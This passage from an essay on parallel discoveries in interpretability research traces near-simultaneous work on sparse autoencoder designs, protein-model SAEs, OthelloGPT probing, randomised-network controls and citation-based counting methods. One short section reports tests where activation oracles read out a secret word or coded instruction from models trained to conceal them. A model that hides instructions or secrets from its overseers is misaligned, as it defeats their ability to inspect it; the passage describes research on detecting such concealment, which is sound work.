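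Both teams had a common source, an interim report that Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published in December 2022. It proposed SAEs as a way to undo superposition. Sharkey then co-wrote the Cunningham paper, which ties that team directly to the report. Anthropic's debt to it is less clear. Bricken and colleagues had been looking for a way to undo superposition since they published *Toy Models of Superposition* in 2022. They gave up on training networks without superposition, tried older algorithms for finding a dictionary of features, and finally chose an SAE that they describe as similar to the one in the interim report. A member of Cunningham's team later wrote that both teams had followed the report's lead, but that he didn't know how directly it had inspired Anthropic.

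He also believed that both teams had been pleasantly surprised to learn of each other's work. Bricken and colleagues cite the Cunningham manuscript, so they had seen it before publishing. But their paper presents features from 90 dictionaries, which they are unlikely to have trained and analysed in under five weeks. Under the rule used for the Lisbon and Osaka cases, this is a parallel result, although both teams drew on a common source.

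Shared software can't explain the duplication, because SAELens came out about half a year later. Both teams worked from a published account of superposition and a published suggestion for dealing with it, which supports the view that duplication comes from shared ideas more than from shared tools. One forum reader took the two papers as a sign that many teams were racing for easy results and that no single team was critical. Two papers are weak evidence for that, especially since one of them shared an author with the report that both teams drew on.

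### Shrinkage and its repairs

Anthropic's version became the usual starting point for new designs, and its main fault, the shrinkage that its sparsity penalty causes, became a common target. Suppose a feature is present at strength s and the decoder already has the right direction for it. The SAE then does best by reporting the strength f that minimises

(s − f)² + λf

and the minimum is at f = s − λ/2. With λ = 1, the SAE reports a feature of strength 1 as 0.5 and one of strength 10 as 9.5. More training won't help, because reporting the true strength would raise the loss.

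The same bias affects the lasso, a statistical method from 1996 with the same kind of penalty, so statisticians already understood it well. Early in 2024, Wright and Sharkey pointed out the bias to interpretability researchers and proposed correcting the strengths after training by adjusting the decoder.

Taggart (2024), in *ProLU*, started from a related fault. An SAE usually learns a negative offset for each feature, which keeps the feature from responding to faint interference. But the offset also lowers the strength when the feature really is present. With an offset of −1, scores of 0.5, 3 and 10 become 0, 2 and 9. The decoder can compensate by multiplying everything by 1.5, which turns the 2 back into 3, but it also turns the 9 into 13.5. Only one strength can come out right. Taggart replaced ReLU with

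ProLU(m, b) = m if m > 0 and m + b > 0, and 0 otherwise

where m is the score before the offset b. The offset now decides only whether the feature is active, so the same three scores become 0, 3 and 10.

This makes the offset hard to learn. Training makes small changes that lower the loss, and a small change in an offset that only switches a feature on or off usually doesn't affect the loss. Taggart therefore gave the training algorithm made-up slopes for the offset. These worked in experiments before Taggart had a justification for them.

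Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the same two jobs in another way. Their encoder, developed at Google DeepMind, computes two scores for each feature:

strength = [gate score > 0] × ReLU(magnitude score)

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The gate decides whether the feature is active, and the magnitude score sets its strength. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer pulls the strengths down. The gate has the same learning problem as Taggart's offset. To solve it, they added a term to the loss that rewards gate scores from which a copy of the decoder could rebuild the activations.

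To reduce the number of weights, the two scores use the same directions and differ only in scale and offset. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that this makes the whole encoder equivalent to a threshold, which leaves a score unchanged if it is above some value θ and sets it to zero otherwise. ProLU is also a threshold of this kind, with θ = −b when b is negative. The two encoders are therefore very similar, but they are trained differently. Taggart kept the penalty on the strengths themselves, so the original cause of shrinkage remained.

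Taggart's post is dated 23 April 2024, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced their work on 25 April. Two days is too short for either to have prompted the other. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call Taggart's work parallel and thank Taggart for a result that gave them more confidence in their own, so they must have heard of it before they published. Neither side reports when it started or when they first made contact.

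The two designs came with quite different evidence. Taggart, a sole author, did 108 training runs on one layer of GPT-2. The eight people at DeepMind tested several places in three models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, and found that gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as ordinary SAEs for similar reconstruction quality. They also had people rate 342 features without knowing which kind of SAE each came from, and the gated features were about as interpretable as the ordinary ones.

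Both sides also came to doubt that better strengths explained most of the improvement. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took an ordinary SAE, froze its directions and relearned only the strengths. This removed the shrinkage but closed little of the gap to the gated SAE, so most of the gain must have come from learning better directions. Taggart suspected that the made-up slopes had helped by steering training towards fewer active features. Together, the two papers gave more reason than either alone to think that shrinkage was not the main problem.

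Someone from a third team, at OpenAI, commented on Taggart's post that they had been working on very similar things but had taken a slightly different route. In June 2024, OpenAI published the TopK SAE, presumably the result of that work. It keeps the k highest scores for each input and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, scores of 3, 1.2 and 0.4 become 3, 1.2 and 0. Since k fixes the number of active features, the loss needs no sparsity penalty and nothing shrinks the feature strengths. In OpenAI's comparison, TopK gave better reconstruction than ProLU at the same sparsity and was about level with the gated design. TopK is a parallel result only if the result is defined broadly as an SAE without shrinkage, because its encoder differs from the other two.

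The JumpReLU SAE, which DeepMind published in July, is easier to classify. It is follow-on work, because several of its inventors had also worked on the gated SAE, and they cited Taggart's and OpenAI's work. Like ProLU, the JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature, and it penalises the number of active features instead of their strengths.

ProLU was also a rediscovery. Another commenter pointed out that he had introduced the same function in a paper ten years earlier. Taggart had not seen the paper, apologised for not searching the literature more thoroughly, and added a citation. He concluded that only the separate threshold for each feature and the way to learn it were new. The invented figures at the end of the last section assumed that no project was both a rediscovery and a parallel result, so they don't allow for cases like ProLU. Because the post now cites the older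 paper, a reader who skips the comments could easily mistake ProLU for follow-on work.

### Nested dictionaries under one name

A larger dictionary should describe a model in finer detail, but it can also make features less accurate than they are in a smaller one. Chanin and others described this problem, called feature absorption, in September 2024. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with E and another for the word "elephant". The first should be active whenever the second is, but the sparsity penalty discourages this because it is higher when both are active.

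Suppose the two features have directions of length 1 at right angles, and the word "elephant" produces activations equal to their sum. With both features active at strength 1, the penalty is 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same activations at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore tends to produce a combined "elephant" feature and a feature for words that start with E, except "elephant". Anyone who studies the second feature will find an exception that is probably due more to the SAE than to the model.

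In December 2024, Noa Nabeshima published a remedy on a forum and called it a Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian dolls that fit inside one another. About a week later, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, published the same idea under the same name. In both versions, the SAE has to rebuild the activations several times, each time with only the first m features in its dictionary. The loss adds up the errors:

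L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + a sparsity term

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features. The early features have to manage without the later ones, so they can't leave particular words to them.

In the "elephant" example, suppose the feature for E comes first, the "elephant" feature comes second, and λ is 0.1. If both features are active on "elephant", the error is 1 with the first feature alone and 0 with both, and the penalty is 0.2, so the loss is 1.2. If absorption leaves only the second feature active, the error is 2 with the first feature alone and 0 with both, and the penalty is 0.14. The loss is then 2.14, so absorption no longer lowers it.

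The remedy is only partial, because the first feature in the example could reduce its error further by tilting slightly towards "elephant". A reader of Nabeshima's post found this effect in an experiment with one general feature and two specific ones. An SAE with room for a single feature learned the general one with some of the specific ones mixed in, and a Matryoshka SAE learned the same mixture.

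The evidence that the two projects were independent is unusually good. Soon after Nabeshima's post appeared, a member of the other team replied that they had been working on something very similar, would publish the following week, and had already found that the method greatly reduced absorption in Gemma-2-2B. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda also state that they worked independently and in parallel, and they credit Tom White with first suggesting that Matryoshka methods might suit SAEs. The projects share a name because both adapt Matryoshka representation learning, a 2022 method that trains a list of numbers so that its first part is useful alone.

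In February 2025, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek presented a third version in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*. CLIP is a model that represents images and text in the same space. The table compares the three versions.

| | Nabeshima | Bussmann, Leask and Nanda | Zaigrajew and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2024 | About a week later | February 2025 |
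| Main model studied | Small model of children's stories | Gemma-2-2B | CLIP |
| What is nested | First m features, with m drawn at random | First m features, with five fixed values of m | The k strongest features, for several values of k |
| Order of features | Re-sorted during training | Left to training | No fixed order |
| Main aim | Less absorption | Less absorption | Better balance of sparsity and reconstruction |

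Zaigrajew and colleagues write that the Matryoshka SAE had been "proposed independently in concurrent work" and cite both forum posts. The evidence of independence is weaker here than for the December pair, because the posts had been public for about two months when the CLIP paper appeared, and the paper gives no starting date. Still, its design is different enough that they are unlikely to have copied it from either post, and anyone who knew the 2022 method could have arrived at it separately.

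It is also doubtful whether this is the same method. In the other two versions, a feature's place in the dictionary is fixed, so the early features have to be general. Zaigrajew and colleagues instead select the strongest features separately for each input. If "elephant" is the strongest feature for a picture of an elephant, it may be the only one used at the smallest level, so a general "animal" feature need not activate. They mention absorption only as a possible reason why some of their features overlap. The CLIP paper is therefore a third parallel result in applying Matryoshka learning to SAEs, but not in nesting dictionaries to stop absorption.

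### From competitors to co-authors

The reply to Nabeshima's post suggested that the two December teams collaborate, or at least coordinate to avoid repeating each other's work. Nabeshima welcomed the idea and thought independent confirmation was valuable too. By March 2025 the teams had a joint paper, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025). A coin toss decided whether Bussmann or Nabeshima was listed first.

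Working together, they settled whether to use fixed or random sizes, which the separate posts had left open. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda had guessed that fixed sizes would make training more stable, while random ones would avoid an arbitrary choice. Fixed sizes scored slightly better in the joint team's comparison, and the team then used them to train SAEs with 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B. With an average of 40 features active at a time, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an otherwise similar SAE without nesting. The nested SAE reconstructed the activations slightly less well, explaining 70 per cent of the variation instead of 72, and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

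The joint paper also kept Nabeshima's closer look at individual features in the small model. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, which responded to "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature often did not respond to "Lily" and "Sue" because each name now had its own feature. In a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features, the feature for female words responded to the names again. A benchmark score would not have shown this, but Nabeshima's small model was a less convincing test of whether the method worked at scale, so each team had evidence the other lacked.

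Bussmann and colleagues published the paper at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, where the CLIP paper also appeared. Anyone counting duplicates in the proceedings would find the two Matryoshka papers but miss the clearest parallel result, because the teams that produced it had merged. Confidential deposits in the Protein Data Bank would have recorded such a pair, but in interpretability the only record is the forum posts and the comments below them.

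### A known fault and a small set of parts

Each of these cases began with a published problem. Researchers knew about superposition by 2022, shrinkage by early 2024 and absorption by September 2024. The first repairs for shrinkage and absorption each followed within a few months. The solutions drew on existing methods from elsewhere in machine learning, such as thresholds, gates and Matryoshka learning. A team searching the older literature for a remedy would have had few candidates, so it is not surprising that several teams chose similar ones.

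Shared software probably mattered less. DeepMind used its own code for the gated SAEs, and the two December teams each published their own code. Taggart relied on shared materials, including a public model, a text collection prepared by someone else, and Anthropic's procedure for reviving features that stop responding during training, but these could as easily have supported another project. Software had a clearer effect on testing, because Bussmann, Leask and Nanda could use the test for absorption that *SAEBench* already included.

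The researchers were also closely connected. Sharkey worked on the interim report, the Cunningham paper and the first repair for shrinkage. Nanda co-authored both the gated SAE paper and the second Matryoshka post. Nabeshima commented on a draft of *ProLU*, and Taggart gave feedback on the joint Matryoshka paper. These connections are consistent with the teams' reports that they worked independently, since people can talk often without mentioning an unfinished result. But a passing remark, like White's suggestion, can reach two teams that never discuss it with each other, and shared acquaintances would then explain the parallel results as much as shared tools.

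Parallel results can be roughly counted for SAE designs, though not for the field as a whole. Bussmann and colleagues compared the Matryoshka SAE with six others: the standard ReLU design, TopK, BatchTopK (which lets the number of active features vary between inputs), gated, JumpReLU, and one that changes its sparsity penalty during training. At least three of the seven (the standard, gated and Matryoshka designs) have a documented parallel result. TopK would be a fourth under a looser definition of a parallel result.

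Three in seven is far above the 5 per cent that Hill and Stein found for protein structures, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The seven are designs that people thought good enough to test against, so they are more comparable to the promising structures that attracted the most races. The list leaves out failed designs. It also leaves out transcoders, for which there is no comparably clear evidence of a second independent team. The count gives some support to the idea that parallel results are common among the most successful improvements to a shared tool. It can't show that sharing made them more common, because there is no similar list from the years before SAEs, and the oldest of the three pairs dates from before the shared software existed.

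## Parallel results from applying the tools, and from newer methods

Most people who use SAEs train an existing design or download a trained SAE, apply it to a model and report what they find. Like the biologists with cheaper mice, they can choose among many questions, so they should produce fewer parallel results than people who design SAEs, unless several teams ask the same question about the same model.

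### Several teams and one board game

OthelloGPT is a small language model that learned to predict legal moves from transcripts of the board game Othello. Its training data contained no boards, but earlier researchers had found that its activations represent the board. A linear probe can use them to classify each of the 64 squares as empty, holding a piece of the player to move, or holding an opponent's piece. Researchers rarely know in advance which features a model has, and because they knew some of OthelloGPT's, it was an obvious place to test whether an SAE could find them.

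In early 2024, a member of Cunningham's team published such a test on a forum, using a new copy of OthelloGPT and an SAE with 1,024 features. The test randomly paired positions in which a square was in a given state with positions in which it wasn't. A feature passed if it was more active on the first kind of position in over 90 per cent of pairs. Probes passed on 180 of the 192 combinations of square and state. The SAE passed on 9, and all 9 features only distinguished empty squares from occupied ones.

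A member of another group replied that the group had trained SAEs of several sizes on the original OthelloGPT and found extremely similar results. They had not written these up, and after reading the post they no longer thought they had to. The group had its results before it saw the post, so this is a parallel result. It is also a case of scooping, though nobody seems to have minded. Someone suggested that the group could publish just a list of the differences.

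The new copy of OthelloGPT got 5 per cent of its predictions wrong, compared with 0.01 per cent for the original, and a reader worried that this might explain the poor result. The second group's work on the original model made that explanation less likely, but the group's comment gave no figures. Readers also suggested using earlier layers and separate encoder and decoder weights. With those changes, the number of combinations found rose from 9 to 33.

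Other people had been working on similar projects, and the forum post's author was surprised at how many. A third researcher was writing up work on SAEs trained on the original model and had also found few simple features in its later layers. An academic group had posted a related preprint in February. *Studying the benefits and limitations of sparse auto-encoders for compositional reasoning tasks*, a student project on an MIT course website, had applied SAEs to an Othello model in 2023.

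The forum test and the second group's work both predate SAELens. Both groups had a published method for training SAEs and a public model with known features to check the results against. Few language models come with a list of known features, so people who wanted to run such a test had few models to choose from.

### SAEs for proteins

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, usually by filling in hidden amino acids. They predict a protein's structure and function well, but biologists don't know exactly what they have learned. By December 2024, Simon and Zou (2024) had posted *InterPLM*, in which they trained SAEs on ESM-2, a widely used family of these models. On 8 February 2025, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) reported SAEs trained on a version of ESM-2 about 80 times larger, in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*.

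Both teams found that many of the features match things biologists already recognise, such as binding sites, helices and whole functional regions. The studies differ in most other respects.

| | Simon and Zou | Adams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version of ESM-2 | 8 million parameters | 650 million parameters |
| SAE design | Sparsity penalty | TopK |
| Main test of a feature | Does it match one of 433 concepts in a protein database? | Does it pick out one family of proteins? |
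| Further results | Labels missing from the database; changing the model's predictions | Features that help predict heat stability and location in the cell |

Adams and colleagues describe Simon and Zou's work as concurrent, but they also write that their own "builds on this foundation" with a larger model and new analyses. Both could be true if they had their main result before reading the other paper and then planned the later analyses around it. They don't give a starting date, so the evidence that they worked independently is their own statement, and it is stronger evidence for the shared finding than for the rest of the paper.

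The number of features each team found depends heavily on how it scored them. Simon and Zou use the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of a feature's activations that fall inside the right region, and recall is the share of the region that the feature covers. One of their features responds to just two amino acids in a region called the tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.011, so its F1 score is only 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore changed the definition of recall to the share of *regions* in which the feature responds at least once. The feature responds in all 45 of the test examples, so its recall and its F1 score rise to 1.

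Under this definition, up to 2,548 features in a layer scored above 0.5 for some concept, compared with at most 46 of the model's own neurons. Adams and colleagues instead tested whether a feature could identify the members of a protein family with an F1 score above 0.7. A feature like the one for tyrosine recombinases might pass both tests, and would then appear as a functional region in one paper and a protein family in the other. Two teams with identical dictionaries could therefore report findings that look different.

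Each team also found things the other did not. Simon and Zou found a feature that responds to a short pattern called a Nudix box. The feature was strongly active on a protein that their database did not label as having the pattern, and they confirmed with a second database that it does. Adams and colleagues found that features specific to one protein family were most common in the early to middle layers, and that sparser or larger SAEs had more of them.

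The teams shared less software than teams that study language models do. Each released its own training code, and there was no established collection of protein SAEs to download. Both used ESM-2, large public protein databases, and designs that had already worked on language. Simon and Zou also thank Alex Tamkin and Nicholas Joseph, who both worked on *Towards Monosemanticity*, for helpful discussions. But both teams could have got the idea from the published papers alone, since trying SAEs on another kind of language model was an obvious next step.

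### Later protein papers

Several more papers followed within months. *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also dates from February, but it is unclear whether it was independent. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), from March, is follow-on work. It cites both earlier studies and notes that they used smaller versions of ESM-2. It uses the 3-billion-parameter version, which is part of a well-known program for predicting protein structures. It also adapts the Matryoshka design, then about three months old.

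*Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, 2025), published in *PNAS* that August, reported much the same main finding as Simon and Zou's preprint. MIT News' announcement, *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, presented the work as a new approach, although the preprint was by then eight months old. Journals are slow to publish, so the work could have begun before the preprint appeared, and the gap doesn't make it a rediscovery. Without a starting date or an acknowledgement from either side, it can't count as a parallel result either.

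Of these five papers, two form a parallel result, one is follow-on work and two are unclear. The list isn't complete, so two in five is not a duplication rate. The word "parallel" in a paper is also not reliable evidence of a parallel result. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), a later protein study, describes the extension of SAEs to structure prediction as "parallel work", but this probably refers to the March paper that cited its predecessors.

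Publishing second did the later teams little visible harm. Adams and colleagues presented their paper as a spotlight at ICML 2025, Gujral and colleagues published in *PNAS*, and Simon and Zou's work later appeared in *Nature Methods*. But these three successful papers can't show that publishing second does less harm in interpretability than in structural biology, because a team that gave up after seeing *InterPLM* wouldn't be among them.

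### Features in networks that have learned nothing

The features an SAE finds might come from the text and not from anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), at the University of Bristol, tested this on Pythia, a set of open language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, then trained SAEs on the original and randomised versions.

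A language model wrote a description of each of 100 features sampled from each SAE. It then saw passages with some words marked, and judged from the description whether those words activate the feature. It did about as well with features from randomised models as with features from trained ones. Its results were clearly different only in a control where the same word had a new random vector each time it appeared.

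One explanation that Heap and colleagues offer is that text already consists of sparse features, and that a random network mostly preserves them. Suppose three words have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and a random layer multiplies them by

[2 1; 0 1]

where the semicolon again starts a new row. The results are (2, 0), (−0.13, 0.87) and (−1.87, −0.87). The layer has learned nothing, but each word still has a direction of its own, so an SAE can find a feature for it. The description "active on this word" will also be accurate. Heap and colleagues found signs of this in the real models. In the randomised ones, features mostly responded to one word or a few. In the trained ones, they became less tied to particular words in later layers.

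Simon and Zou had already done a similar experiment as a control. They shuffled the numbers within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and trained the SAEs again. Hundreds of features still responded to a particular amino acid, but none matched a concept in the protein database. Both teams found that an SAE can extract features for single words or amino acids from a network that has learned nothing.

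Simon and Zou drew a different lesson than Heap and colleagues because they used a different test. A feature for one word is easy to describe, so it scores well when the test is whether a description fits, but badly when the test is whether the feature marks a binding site. Simon and Zou therefore took the control as evidence that their more complex features came from what the model had learned, while Heap and colleagues took the same kind of result as a warning about a popular way to score SAEs.

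This probably isn't a parallel result. The main findings differ, and neither team was the first to see the effect, since Simon and Zou mention earlier observations of it in randomised language models. But one team's main finding overlaps with the other team's control experiment, which someone comparing only titles and abstracts would miss. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, Korznikov and others have since randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model, which checks for a different source of misleading features.

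### Confirmation from separate tests

Kantamneni and others also ran a probing experiment like the one that led Google DeepMind's team to change direction. They found that SAE probes lost some of their advantage when the researchers took equal care with the ordinary activations. At least one earlier study had combined SAE features from a whole passage but given the ordinary probe only the activations at the last position. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that Kantamneni's team let the ordinary probe use the whole passage too, with more weight on the most relevant positions.

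Adams and colleagues ran a similar comparison on proteins. For tasks with one answer per protein, such as its location in the cell, they averaged over the full sequence for both the SAE probes and the ordinary ones. The SAE probes did about as well as the ordinary ones on all four tasks, and better in most layers at predicting whether an amino acid was part of a helix or a strand. The team had expected SAEs to be competitive, partly because of 2024 work by Kantamneni and others, so the two studies were not entirely independent on this question.

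These two results and DeepMind's would count as duplicates only if sharing a conclusion as broad as "SAE probes are not much better than ordinary ones" were enough. The three experiments used different data and got different answers, so together they are more useful than three copies of one experiment.

Shared tools can make such confirmation weaker. Suppose SAEs are useful for probing, but an experiment has a one in five chance of missing this because its SAE is poor. If two teams each train their own SAEs, the chance that both miss it is one in 25. If both download the same SAE, the chance remains one in five, because a poor SAE would mislead both teams. The second experiment then guards against mistakes in the first team's data or code, but not against a flaw in the SAE. The Othello groups each trained their own SAEs, so in this respect their results confirm each other better than if they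 had used the same one.

Duplicate work is useful for negative results in a way it may not be for new designs. A single failure could be due to an unlucky choice of dataset or a badly trained SAE, so a team has good reason to wait for a second before it abandons a method. Similar findings from elsewhere were part of the reason DeepMind's team moved to other problems.

### Models that answer questions about activations

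If shared SAE tools cause most parallel results, methods that don't use SAEs should produce fewer. One such method became popular in late 2025. Researchers train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language, instead of breaking the activations into features.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe a general version. The prompt might be "Is this a positive sentiment?", preceded by a few placeholders. At each placeholder, they add an activation vector v from the model under study to the oracle's own activations h:

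h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula keeps the direction of v but rescales it to the length of h. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so v = (0, 2) and v = (0, 200) both become (0, 5), and adding the result to h gives (3, 9). The oracle can therefore accept activations of any size, including differences between two models' activations.

The oracles' training set had about a million examples. In each, an oracle had to answer a question about hidden instructions that a model had received, answer a yes-or-no question about a text, or give the words before or after the point where the activations came from. The last task needs no human labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like.

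One test used models that give hints about a secret word but are trained never to say it. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, models had to follow a coded instruction without revealing it, and the corresponding scores were 59 and 52 per cent. The oracles matched or beat earlier methods that examine the model's internals on all four main tasks. However, they quite often give wrong answers without indicating uncertainty. They also don't show how the model arrived at anything, so they are more a way of reading a model's contents than of reverse engineering it.

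### Looking for parallel oracles

Two pairs of 2024 papers on this method may be parallel results. *PatchScopes* and *SelfIE* both put activations into a copy of a model, without training it further, and had it put them into words. *LatentQA* and *Meta-Models* both trained a model to do this. Karvonen and colleagues cite each pair together and say that *Activation Oracles* builds directly on *LatentQA*, but they don't report whether the earlier teams knew of each other's work. Close dates and similar ideas are not enough to show that the results were parallel.

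Counting papers also overstates the number of competing groups in the field. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) cites seven works, from 2024 to 2026, as part of an emerging paradigm of training models to explain activations in words. These are partly the work of one group of people continuing its own research. Jacob Steinhardt is the lead author of one and a co-author of another, and Kit Fraser-Taliente, who seems to have led one of the 2026 works, had worked on *Activation Oracles*.

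Possible rivals also worked together. *Activation Oracles* has eleven authors from six institutions, including Anthropic, Northeastern University and Truthful AI. Among them are Karvonen, who had earlier led the work on *SAEBench*, and Subhash Kantamneni, who had led the critical study of SAE probes. They might have produced several similar papers if they had worked separately. When researchers collaborate from the start, they leave no duplicate papers to find and no pair of forum posts showing that duplication was possible.

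There is too little evidence to say whether parallel results are rarer outside the SAE toolkit. The best-documented example without SAEs is still the pair of task-vector papers from October 2023, and one pair is too few to estimate how often such results would occur without shared tools.

Oracles may eventually provide a better test, because the conditions are now like those in which SAE designers kept arriving at similar results. Karvonen and colleagues released their code and trained models, and training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took the equivalent of only 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor. They also published a list of likely improvements, including better question-and-answer data and examples made from the model's own writing. By June 2026, *Building Better Activation Oracles* had tried both, along with activations from several layers at once and a stronger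 version of the formula above. It also introduced a common set of tests, AObench, much as *SAEBench* had done for SAEs. Any other team that read the same list could have started on the same improvements the previous winter.

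## What counts and researchers' reports show

No one appears to have published a count of parallel results in mechanistic interpretability yet, or of papers in the field that declare concurrent work. People have audited the field's papers for other purposes. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. It reports on ten papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, and gives evidence for each judgement. The nearest substitutes for a count of duplicated results are methods that researchers developed for other sciences. Most of these methods rely on citations.

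### Papers that later authors cite together

When two teams make the same discovery, later authors often credit both at once. Bikard, who studies business strategy, used this to find recent simultaneous discoveries automatically, and published the list with *Idea Twins*. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, compares the list's 10,927 twins with the 29.3 million papers in PubMed, a medical database. That would mean fewer than 4 twin discoveries per 10,000 papers. Clancy warns against treating this as a rate, because the algorithm finds only pairs with the right mix of characteristics. Its twins tend to have similar texts and close publication dates, and journals often print them back to back. Two papers that nobody cites could report the same result without appearing on the list.

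Li and colleagues look instead for papers that replaced the same earlier work. Their starting point is the disruption index, or D-index, which divides later papers into three groups. Nᵢ is the number that cite a given paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. The index is

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ).

If the three numbers are 60, 20 and 120, D is 40/200, or 0.2. That is close to the top 2 per cent of the 40 million journal articles they examined. With C = Nᵢ + Nⱼ for the paper's own citations, the same formula becomes

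D = [(Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / C] × 1 / (1 + Nₖ/C).

The first factor, 0.5 in the example, measures how far researchers who cite the paper have stopped citing its references. The second, 0.4, is small when the references are still cited much more widely than the paper. Nₖ is typically about two and a half times the citations of the most-cited reference, so a paper gets a high score only if its citation count is comparable to that reference's.

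Li and colleagues therefore treat papers with high D scores as multiples if they share a most-cited reference. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for example, both reformulated Kurt Gödel's 1931 results in the 1930s. Among 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and D above 0.2, the number of papers per shared reference had a long tail, so large groups were much more common than they would be if discoveries were independent random events. In Price's apple model, which assumes such independence, five or more hands reach for only about 4 apples in 1,000 when the average is one hand per apple, and ten or more reach for about one in nine million.

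Some of that tail may come from the method. A few references are cited far more than the rest, so they would be the most-cited reference of many papers even if those papers had little else in common. Li and colleagues found that high-scoring papers shared a field with their most-cited reference 62 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent expected by chance. But they used only 292 fields, so two papers in the same field, such as molecular biology, can be about different problems. The long tails in Merton's and Simonton's hand-collected lists are better evidence that a few discoveries attract many teams.

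### When rivals cite each other

In 1964, François Englert and Robert Brout proposed a mechanism that gives elementary particles their mass, and Peter Higgs independently published a version weeks later. *Measuring Disruption and Simultaneous Discoveries*, by Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, reports a disruption index (D) of 0.15 for Englert and Brout's paper and −0.27 for Higgs's, although both describe the same physics.

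A citation between rivals can cause this. Suppose 100 papers cite Osaka's paper on the quotation feature. Ten of them also cite its references, and another 80 also cite Lisbon's paper. A further 100 papers cite only Osaka's references. Osaka's D is (90 − 10)/200, or 0.4. If Osaka had cited Lisbon, the 80 papers would have counted as citing both Osaka and its references. Papers that cite Lisbon but not Osaka would also have been added to the denominator. With 20 of those, D would be (10 − 90)/220, or −0.36. Interpretability researchers often add such references, as Bricken and colleagues did for the Cunningham manuscript, so a search for high D could miss the parallel results that teams acknowledged most carefully.

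Kim and colleagues developed a measure that copes better with these cases. They train a model on random walks through the citation network, which gives each paper two lists of numbers. The past vector p reflects the work the paper builds on, and the future vector f reflects the work that builds on it. Their measure of disruptiveness is

1 − cos(f, p)

where the cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Both Higgs-mechanism papers score 0.96. Two papers that lead to the same later research should also have similar future vectors, so Kim and colleagues searched 54.9 million papers for pairs whose future vectors were nearest neighbours.

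One study found 18,417 possible simultaneous discoveries and confirmed 64 of the 80 highly cited pairs it checked by hand. A team that splits one discovery between two papers can produce much the same citations as two teams that make it separately, so anyone counting parallel results would also need to check who wrote each paper.

Bikard's method and this one each identify about 7 papers in 10,000, counting both papers in each pair. Hill and Stein found that 500 in 10,000 protein structures were involved in races. The sciences differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the records. Hill and Stein could see finished projects whether or not anyone cited them, while the citation methods depend on both papers becoming reasonably well known.

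### A search of one machine-learning conference

The closest thing to a count for interpretability is in Huang's *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). Huang applied the future-vector method to 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found 483,809 pairs from the same year with very similar future vectors. Huang then kept only the pairs in which the two papers shared no authors, each had at least three citations from other ICLR papers, and both belonged to an identifiable topic. Only 162 pairs remained, and the two papers were on the same topic in only 4 of them.

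Finally, Huang required that neither paper in a pair cite the other and that enough later papers cite both. Among the 80 most similar pairs, only one pair of papers on the same topic passed. Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries are much rarer in AI than in physics, perhaps because preprints circulate early enough for a second team to cite the first.

The search doesn't establish this. The three-citation requirement alone removed 482,516 pairs, most of which the method could not assess. The final check also rejects any pair in which one team cites the other. Even the one confirmed pair is doubtful. Judging by their titles, one paper is about how robots learn which lengths matter when fitting objects into spaces, and the other is a benchmark for safe handling with robot hands.

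A search within one conference would also miss nearly all the parallel results described so far. The two task-vector papers appeared at different conferences, Anthropic published its SAE paper on its own website, and several other results first appeared on forums.

### Similar words and similar ideas

Comparing papers' texts avoids having to wait for citations, but the growth of science can distort the result. Shu and Pan (2023), in *The survival of scientific stylization*, measured the average distance between each paper and the five most similar papers from the same field and year. Across 58 million papers, this distance fell from 0.613 in the 1960s to 0.427 in the 2010s. Some of this fall would occur even if nobody's choice of topic changed, because papers get closer together as their number grows, like points added to a line of fixed length.

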